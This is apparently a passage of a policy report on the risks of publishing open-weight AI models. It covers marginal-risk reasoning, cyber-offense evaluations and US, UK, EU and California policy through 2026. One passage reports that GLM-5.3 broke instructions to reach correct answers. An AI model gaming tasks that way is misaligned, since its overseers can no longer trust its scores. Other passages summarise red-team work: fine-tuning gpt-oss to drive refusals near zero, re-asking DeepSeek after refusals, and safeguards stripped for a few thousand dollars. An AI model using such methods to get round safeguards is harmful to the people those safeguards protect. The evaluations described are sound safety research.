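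Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework also leaves out "unknown unknowns", which include misuse that nobody has thought of. This omission matters more for published weights than for most products, because a developer cannot recall the weights after an unforeseen misuse appears. Publishing may also have unexpected benefits. Kapoor and colleagues say that the framework cannot by itself settle whether to release a model, since it does not weigh the benefits of publishing or the downsides of withholding.

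It also does not determine who has to produce the evidence. A lack of research favors publication if developers may publish until someone proves marginal risk, but delay if they must first show that the risk is small. Evidence of harm will also tend to be thin, since criminals can run a downloaded model unobserved. Still, the failed forecasts about encryption are a reason to ask for more than a prediction. Developers seem best placed to provide the evidence, since they have the model first and can test it while they can still decide not to publish.

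The most serious difficulty is that the baseline rises, because each published model becomes part of the existing technology against which people judge the next one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment that governments commissioned after the first AI safety summit, calls this a "boiling frog" scenario, in which many small additions amount to a large risk that nobody approved.

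Suppose criminals use downloadable models to carry out 100 successful attacks on hospitals a year, each new release raises that number by 5%, and a regulator allows any release that adds less than 10%. In the last column, hospitals also improve their defenses enough between releases to prevent 5% of the attacks.

| Releases so far | Attacks a year, same defenses | Attacks a year, improving defenses |
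|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 128 | 99 |
| 10 | 163 | 98 |
| 15 | 208 | 96 |

If defenses don't change, the regulator approves every release and the number of attacks doubles. The *International AI Safety Report* therefore says companies or regulators should set a tolerable level of risk before they consider marginal risk. It also says that better defenses can keep the added risk low even as models improve, as the last column shows.

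A fixed limit also has problems. If the regulator had set it at 150 attacks, the ninth release would have been the first to exceed it. Its developer could object that the model raised the number of attacks by no larger a percentage than each of the previous eight, and refusing the release would not remove those eight from anyone's computer. Marginal risk helps estimate what one release will change, but it is a poor guide to how much harm a whole series of releases should be allowed to cause.

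Some developers of open models now accept this. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* for the Chinese safety organization Concordia AI and for Z.AI, which makes the open-weight GLM models. They use "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" as early warnings. They want evaluators to raise the alarm at a lower level of ability for open models than for closed ones, because a developer cannot add protections after publishing weights. They also use marginal-risk baselines, but say most evaluations still do not measure against them.

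### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach what it calls High capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking. It also asked whether the model's release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

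The first question sets a fixed limit and the second is about marginal risk, so OpenAI had an answer to the problem of rising baselines. It defines a model as having High capability if the model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested for these risks. Developers had usually measured how often an open model refused harmful requests, but that is a poor measure of the risk from a model that anyone can retrain. Wallace and colleagues instead acted as the attacker, which they assumed to be a skilled team that could spend more than a million dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

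They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained it in hacking on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve hidden text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test, along with five simulated computer networks that the model had to attack from start to finish.

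The extra training hardly helped. The model's score on the professional challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below that of o3, a closed model OpenAI already sold. Neither model got through any of the simulated networks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused a hacking task in these tests, so there was no safeguard to remove. It failed mostly because it misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon.

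Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges if it had 367 attempts at each, so persistence would have helped an attacker somewhat. Someone who made that many attempts on a live network would probably attract attention. But a well-funded attacker who searches open source code on a private computer can try as often as they like, and this is the case that Kapoor and colleagues had considered.

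In biology, the fine-tuned model was generally the best of the open models, but usually by a small margin. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase biological risk, had not reached High capability in either field, and was safe enough to publish.

The study by Wallace and colleagues is much closer to what Kapoor and colleagues had asked for than the work they graded. It describes the attacker, measures against existing models and lists its own weaknesses, such as simple software tools and training data without any previously unknown real-world flaws. It contains little about defenses. For hacking, it compared gpt-oss only with o3, so it did not measure how much gpt-oss added beyond other open models. It did make that comparison for biology, but without giving the other models the same malicious training. Wallace and colleagues note that this underestimates what those models could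 do, so gpt-oss probably added even less than the scores suggest.

They also warned developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could gradually make open models dangerous even if no single release raised the risk much. AI companies were all trying to fix their models' poor time management and clumsy use of tools.

### How well open-weight models hack in 2026

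Less than a year later, an open-weight model attacked a simulated company network from start to finish. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built the network, called "The Last Ones", which has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. In July 2026, AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 ten attempts. The model completed the attack once and reached step 17 on average.

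Z.AI's GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking until then, had reached step 11 on average. The strongest closed American models averaged 28.5 steps. Of the two most reliable, one finished in six of its ten attempts and the other in seven. The simulated network was easier than a real one because nobody was defending it, there was no penalty for setting off an alarm, and its designers had built in a route to the end.

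Writing exploits was harder for the open models. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google Chrome that runs code from websites, and scores how far it gets toward taking control. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, in which an attacker can run any code they choose, while the best closed models reached it on an average of about 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities. The security company Irregular likewise found, in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, that Kimi K3 could keep a long attack going much better than GLM-5.2 but solved none of Irregular's hardest set of problems.

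Safeguards did little to hinder these tests. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, evaluators asked again, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Price was not much of an obstacle either. AISI estimated that one long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

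By the autumn, GLM-5.3 had the best score of any open-weight model on the Epoch AI index that Barry used to measure the lag in hacking skills. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reported that it succeeded at multi-stage attacks in Irregular's tests but also broke instructions, which makes some scores harder to trust. Other tests suggest a smaller lag. In November, K-News' *DeepSeek почти сравнялась с секретной моделью OpenAI в тестах на кибервзлом* (2026) reported that, on a test by the evaluation company Vals, a DeepSeek model came close to Daybreak, a hacking model that OpenAI offers only to selected users.

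### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, shows how a developer can use marginal risk to justify a release. The model is Kimi K3 with much more training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot saw the model's hacking ability rise steadily during this training and traced the rise to security material in its general training data and security tasks among the problems it practiced on. Moonshot removed both from the version it planned to publish and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

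It measured the effect with its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to write an exploit that lets it run arbitrary code. Constantin also gives the results for two other open-weight models.

| Model | Share of exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
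| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as published | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The cuts lowered the model's score from above DeepSeek's to below it, so on this test, publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro added nothing to what people could already download. But the share of tasks it solved was more than double that of the model Moonshot had released three months earlier. An analyst could use either comparison to describe the marginal risk.

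Moonshot said it did not want open weights to extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Despite the word "absolute", this limit moves. Each time a closed developer releases a stronger model, Moonshot's rule will allow a stronger open one three months later, much as the invented regulator kept approving 5% increases. The rule also treats closed models as if they were as available to criminals as downloadable ones.

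The rule at least gives defenders some time, and Moonshot deserves credit for publishing a comparison that makes its own precautions look modest. Moonshot argues that open models also help defenders, such as teams checking code that nobody has reviewed for years.

Removing data has had limited success elsewhere too. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of material from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general capability that had not had that material reduced. Moonshot's figures also describe only the model as published. To learn how much the cuts would hinder a determined attacker, Moonshot would have to try to train the ability back in, as OpenAI did.

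### The 2024 assumptions today

Kapoor and colleagues compared open models with fuzzers and Metasploit. Unlike either tool, Kimi K3 can work through a small, weakly defended network without a person choosing each step. Compared with those tools, open-weight models as a group no longer have a low marginal risk. A single new release may still add very little to the risk from open-weight models already available.

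The first assumption in these analyses, that defenders would have better access to the best tools, holds for some defenders. The strongest models are closed, and Anthropic gave about 200 organizations early access to Mythos Preview. In AISI's tests, open models trailed by four to seven months, which AISI describes as time for defenders to prepare. But most hospitals and small companies had no early access.

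Open models can partly make up for this. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in 2026, the company used the open model GLM-5.2 to defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI thought this overstated, because hospitals can't change their tactics in a week as ransomware gangs can. Hugging Face also has a staff of AI engineers, which a typical victim lacks.

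The second assumption was that defenders would invest in using the tools. Large companies have done so, as Mozilla's repairs to Firefox show. But Kapoor and colleagues were thinking mainly about finding flaws, and the backlog from Project Glasswing shows that in 2026 there are too few people to fix them.

The third assumption, that the balance would not change dramatically, is now the most doubtful. AISI says that in April 2026 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing in 2023. Such jumps can help both attackers and defenders, and there is little public evidence so far of attackers using the flaws AI has found, but nobody can now simply assume that the balance will stay the same. To defend the 2024 verdict today, an advocate of open weights would have to show that defenders can repair most serious flaws in the months before a downloadable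 model can find them.

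## What did governments take from the software comparison?

Officials can mention a precedent without relying on it, so this section treats a precedent as shaping a decision only if the case for that decision would have been weaker without it. By that standard, the history of software security influenced governments less than its prominence in open letters and comments suggests. The parts that did influence them were rarely the ones that advocates of open weights liked to cite.

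### What NTIA asked

NTIA's consultation began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. Section 4.6 gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public about models with widely available weights and send the president a report on their risks and benefits, with recommendations. The section did not restrict publishing weights.

It covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that have at least tens of billions of weights and could seriously endanger security or public health. One example was a model that could find and exploit software flaws automatically. A model could qualify even if its developer had added safeguards, which was sensible because users can remove them.

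*Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the request for comment that NTIA published in February 2024, had nine groups of questions. In question 6a, the agency asked how open source software policy was "analogous (or not)" to the availability of weights, and what lessons the history of open source software and open data offered. NTIA was inviting arguments both for and against the software comparison.

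NTIA put its question about the software comparison, 6a, under legal and business issues. It asked about security under other headings, including how the risks of open weights compared with those of closed models and other software. A commenter could therefore answer 6a by citing Linux's commercial success without discussing whether openness had made Linux secure. NTIA also asked for historical examples bearing on whether weights like those of closed models would become widely available anyway, which suited Meta's argument about leaks.

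The agency counted 332 comments. Meta and CDT cited Linus's law and the encryption controls, while Withers argued that people cannot find bugs in a neural network the way they do in code. Several other commenters focused more on how weights spread. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups, pointed out that a release cannot be undone and that developers can hardly monitor what follows. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open source code, said that most things people post online stay obscure. It argued that a model becomes widely available only when popular platforms help people find it, so the risk can be managed on those platforms.

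OpenAI told NTIA that it had disrupted hackers linked to foreign governments who were using ChatGPT, which it could do partly because the model ran on its own servers. This was one of the better arguments for closed models in the consultation. NTIA also concluded from the case that such hackers may use closed models even when open ones are available.

Commenters disagreed about whether the government should restrict weights, but they generally accepted marginal risk as the way to decide.

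### How the July 2024 report used software's history

In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA accepted the conclusion that advocates drew from Linus's law. It wrote that open models let more people look for vulnerabilities and create "safety measures and patches", and that this helps developers understand a model's limitations. It offered no evidence from software for this, and the report's main text does not mention Linus's law, Heartbleed, coordinated vulnerability disclosure or the 1990s encryption controls. NTIA also wrote that most useful testing requires weights, but that weights alone are not enough for exhaustive testing.

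NTIA explicitly discussed the history of open source software mainly in its chapter on competition. It credited open source with adding trillions of dollars to the global economy and quoted a prediction that open weights could similarly reduce costs and give consumers more choice. But it also described a part of the history that advocates who cited Linux usually left out. Some technology companies had first fought open source, then embraced it because they could set the standards and benefit from volunteers' unpaid work. The agency thought the same might happen in AI, where a few companies would still control most of the computing power.

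The history of hacking tools had more influence on the security chapter. NTIA noted that attack tools such as Metasploit were already free online and had for years been getting easier for less skilled attackers to obtain. Open models might therefore continue an existing trend, and hackers might keep using methods that already worked. NTIA concluded that the added risk was unclear and probably varied with the type of attack and the attacker's skill. Without this comparison, its case against immediate restrictions would have been weaker.

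It also adopted CISA's distinction between harms that a model's deployer wants and harms that the deployer wants to prevent, and agreed that the second kind is easier to prevent.

NTIA counted a risk from open models as marginal only if it exceeded three others: the risk from closed models, the risk from other technology such as search engines or smaller AI models, and the risk from weights that anyone could already download. The third comparison lets the baseline rise with every release. NTIA did warn that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to publish another, but it did not say how much accumulated risk would be too much.

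The agency's clearest finding of added risk was about fake sexual images and child sexual abuse material, where it judged open models worse than both closed models and older technology. This finding did little to support restrictions under the executive order, because the order covered only very large models and image generators could be much smaller. Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the generators involved, had 860 million weights, far below the order's minimum.

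### Why NTIA recommended monitoring

NTIA considered three policies: restricting weights, monitoring them while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring because it thought the evidence did not justify restrictions but could not rule out the need for them with future models.

It listed several drawbacks of restrictions, which could slow safety research, push developers and investment to other countries, and leave the risk in place if foreign developers kept publishing. A ban would also cut off much of the evidence the government needed to judge whether a ban was right.

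In one sentence of this list, NTIA wrote that some commenters had argued that the First Amendment would protect the publication of weights, as some courts had protected open source software. The agency neither accepted nor rejected the claim. It said that any restriction would need constitutional analysis and that the government should consult First Amendment scholars before acting. NTIA did not need to decide the question because it was not recommending a restriction, and its reasons for monitoring depended little on the encryption cases.

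NTIA acknowledged that, under monitoring, evidence that a model is dangerous might appear only after its release, when nobody can recall it. The agency therefore proposed treating the best closed models as a preview of later open ones. Officials would test closed models and measure the "policymaking runway", the time before open models catch up. They would also decide in advance on a threshold for each risk and possible responses.

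An appendix shows how this might work for a model that helps someone build a weapon. Officials would ask how much training the person needs and how hard the materials are to get. If someone with a master's degree could build it using materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either the model or the materials. If it took a doctorate and heavily regulated materials, the government should do nothing. NTIA offered these thresholds only as an illustration. Like good security practice, its plan allows for protection at several points and does not rely on a secret staying secret.

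NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, less than six months after the report came out. The government followed the recommendation not to restrict weights much more closely than the conditions attached to it. Federal testers continued to examine some models, including Kimi K3, but the government did not adopt NTIA's full system of indicators and thresholds.

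The software comparison contributed to this result mainly by affecting the burden of proof. NTIA asked for evidence that open models were worse than the tools people already had, and in 2024 very little such evidence existed for hacking.

Members of Congress were less willing to wait, and a 2024 bill would have made it easier for the government to control exports of AI systems, including open models. *Curbing Code*, published by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, reported that Microsoft and Google warned of damage to international research and safety work, and that Castro's organization cited the encryption controls as a cautionary tale. Meta stressed that America would lose the chance to set global standards. Congress did not pass the bill, but that is weak evidence that the encryption argument persuaded anyone, since most bills fail and large companies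 opposed this one for several reasons.

### The House of Lords inquiry

The UK House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee had considered the same problem in an inquiry into large language models. It published the results on February 2, 2024, about three weeks before NTIA's request for comment.

The committee thought open models were good for competition and worried that a few large companies might shape the rules to suit themselves. It also saw a credible security risk in the uncontrolled spread of very capable models. It concluded that a complete ban would be disproportionate and probably ineffective. It asked the government's new AI Safety Institute to find ways of tracking models after release and to review whether it was safe to publish the code, weights and training data of some types of model.

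This is close to what NTIA recommended five months later, though the committee was more willing to call the security risk credible. It based its conclusions on competition and the difficulty of enforcing a ban, and did not treat the security record of open source software as proof that open models would be safe. The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, later produced the estimates of how far open models trail closed ones in hacking. Britain did not restrict the publication of weights.

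### The EU's partial exemption

The European Union wrote an idea from open source software into its AI Act, which became law in 2024. Under the act, the developer of a general-purpose model has four basic duties: keeping technical documentation for regulators, giving information to companies that build on the model, having a policy for complying with copyright law, and publishing a summary of the model's training data. The first two do not apply to a model with a free and open source license if the developer also publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use.

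Lawmakers modeled this exemption on software licensing. To qualify, a model must have a license that lets people use, change and share it, much as the Open Source Initiative requires for programs. The European Commission explained in July 2025 guidance that a license that limits the number of users does not qualify. Meta's license for Llama has such a limit, so a model that its developer calls open source may still fail the legal test.

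The law's preamble justifies the exemption mainly by the benefits of open source for research, innovation and economic growth. It also says that publishing the weights and the other required information already provides a good deal of transparency. But it says an open release may reveal little about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright, which is why the last two duties still apply.

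The exemption also does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 for the largest Llama 3.1, so the law would presume systemic risk in a similar new model even if it had a suitable license. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models against theft, whether or not they intend to publish the weights. European lawmakers therefore treated open source as a template for licensing and a source of economic growth, but not as a reason to trust the most capable models.

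### California's SB 1047

California came closer than Congress to passing a law that would have made it legally risky to publish the most capable models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. A later version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage, and would have faced lawsuits if they failed.

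An early version of the bill required a developer to be able to shut a model down completely, which nobody can do once people have downloaded the weights. Developers also feared that they would be responsible for how other people fine-tuned a published model. Both objections arose because developers can't control open weights after release, which was also what worried the bill's supporters.

Wiener changed the bill in response. The shutdown duty would cover only copies under the developer's control, and a company that spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a model would become responsible for the new version. The original developer would still have to consider cheaper modifications, including the removal of safeguards.

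Opponents continued to warn of harm to open source after Wiener narrowed the shutdown requirement. In August, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote in Fortune that the requirement would devastate the open source community, which she credited with innovations including GPS and the internet. She described how open source had contributed to invention but did not show that openness had made software safer.

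Both houses of the legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, although smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous. He did not mention open source. The open source argument clearly changed the bill's text, but there is less evidence that it caused the veto, which also followed heavy lobbying about the cost to California's technology industry.

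A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53. It requires large developers of advanced models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not stop them from publishing weights.

### The 2025 action plan

In February 2025 the Trump administration asked the public for ideas for an AI action plan. Its short notice listed open source development among some 20 possible topics, along with energy, chips and cybersecurity. NTIA had asked a year earlier whether software was a good analogy, but the Trump administration did not. It received more than 10,000 comments.

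The Chinese company DeepSeek had published its R1 model in January 2025, and Americans were surprised by how close it came to the best closed models. A year earlier, officials could still see American open models as technology that China might exploit. NTIA had written in 2024 that many US open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries, and that adversaries could use them to get around American chip controls. It had also suggested that American open models could draw other countries into an ecosystem built on US technology. After R1, drawing them in looked much more urgent.

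The July plan supported open models because startups could use them without depending on one supplier, organizations could keep sensitive data to themselves, and academics needed them for rigorous experiments. It also made a foreign policy argument, that the open models other countries rely on should be American. Its section on open models neither claimed that public scrutiny would make them more secure nor cited the failure of the encryption controls.

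The administration did borrow from software security elsewhere in the plan. It wanted agencies to tell companies what they knew about flaws in AI systems through the existing channels for software vulnerabilities. It treated coordinated disclosure as useful for AI in general and did not connect it to whether weights should be published.

The plan also gave NTIA the new job of bringing people together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. In 2024 the agency had considered promoting openness but chose monitoring instead. Competition with China and the administration's dislike of regulation explain this change better than any new evidence about security.

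### New proposals for restrictions in 2026

China's success with open models soon became an argument for restrictions as well. In July 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, some officials suggested export controls and other limits on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation, the training of Chinese models on the answers of American ones. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, expected Washington to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms can sell them. He added that Beijing was considering its own export restrictions, including on open-weight models.

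Nvidia organized an open letter against a US ban or limits on open weights. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, reported that OpenAI and Google signed only after people noticed their absence, and that Anthropic did not sign. Anthropic said it opposed a ban, but Masnick thought the rules it preferred would take away what made open models useful. The companies' interests may explain some of their positions, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic has never published its own models' weights.

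A commentator in Tech Policy Press criticized the campaign, agreeing that a ban would be a terrible idea but arguing that this was no reason to excuse open models from rules on reducing risk. The White House nevertheless exempted open models from its voluntary checks the following month.

The encryption precedent fits a ban on publication by American companies better than it fits a ban on Chinese models. In the 1990s the US government tried to keep American code from leaving the country, whereas a ban on Chinese models would be meant to keep foreign files out. Officials can also enforce a rule against using a model in a government contract far more easily than a rule against downloading it, because they can inspect the contractor and withhold payment.

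Events in June had given opponents of export controls a newer example than PGP. The day after the Commerce Department restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, Lawfare reported, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised that any business could download it and run it on its own hardware. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen. Neither model could have been built so quickly in response to the order, but the order made both more attractive. The example supports the old warning that controls help foreign competitors.

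By September, members of Congress were working on a bill to promote American open source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws. A government can support American open models and still block a particularly dangerous one, but to do both it needs a way to tell which models are too dangerous.

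### The House report on Chinese models

On November 20, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. In the foreword, they compared these models with telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, and with drones from DJI. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recalled that Congress had been warned about Huawei in 2012. Small carriers kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it.

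The chairs thought models would be harder to remove than equipment on a cell tower, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products. Advocates of open weights had argued that restrictions would fail because models are easy to copy, but the chairs saw this as a reason to act before the models spread further. The history of PGP does not show which argument is stronger.

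Their comparison with Huawei is imperfect because a phone network usually depends on its supplier for parts and updates, while a company can run a downloaded model without any contact with its developer. This gives a foreign developer less leverage than a foreign network supplier. But the model could still contain a hidden backdoor, and a customer may come to depend on the developer for better versions. The chairs also noted that some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

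The foreword also shows how much the argument about hacking tools had changed. In 2024 NTIA had included such tools in its baseline and cited Metasploit as a reason to doubt that open models added much risk. The House Homeland Security Committee used a tool of this kind, combined with a capable model, as an example of the danger. It described a series of attacks on South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026. According to public reports, the attacker had used an open source penetration testing tool from China with a DeepSeek model. The case does not show whether the attacker could have succeeded with an older tool or a closed model.

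The chairs also cited an American developer's September finding that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. The "policymaking runway" that NTIA had asked the government to measure was therefore about five months for this ability, counting from Anthropic's announcement in April. The chairs wrote that anyone could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

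Their 12 recommendations include building American open-weight models, testing Chinese ones systematically, and barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). They did not recommend a general ban on open weights. These measures restrict who may use certain models but leave American developers free to publish.

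The chairs did take one recommendation from software security, an "AI bill of materials" that would tell customers which models a product contains. Software already has such lists, and in 2021 NTIA itself published the minimum information they should include. These lists would have helped companies find Log4j in their products. A list of models would work only if suppliers were honest and well informed, since someone can rename a fine-tuned model and pass it on without saying where it came from. Even so, the recommendation is more practical than an appeal to Linus's law, because it deals with the work that begins after someone has found a flaw.

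### Software precedents in the current debate

People outside government still cite software's history. The Linux Foundation did so in July 2026 when it joined the alliance for open AI security tools, and a month earlier EFF had again argued that code is speech. But the practical questions have changed. *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, 2026) asks what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could carry it out. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that the US government should make safer open models a national priority so that China does not control the field. Both start from the fact that many powerful open models exist, most of them Chinese, which was not true when NTIA asked its question about open source software.

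The encryption cases could become important again if Congress requires a license to release a model. In early December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act would place government testers inside AI companies and let the commerce secretary stop a release. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. If such a power covered open weights, officials would have to use it before publication, and a developer could challenge it as a prior restraint.

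Timing is a more immediate problem. Hashim and colleagues considered the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills but noted that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the power to issue emergency orders would come almost at once. If open models keep trailing closed ones by four to seven months, as AISI estimates, anyone will be able to download models that can hack as well as today's best closed ones about a year before most of the act's protections begin.
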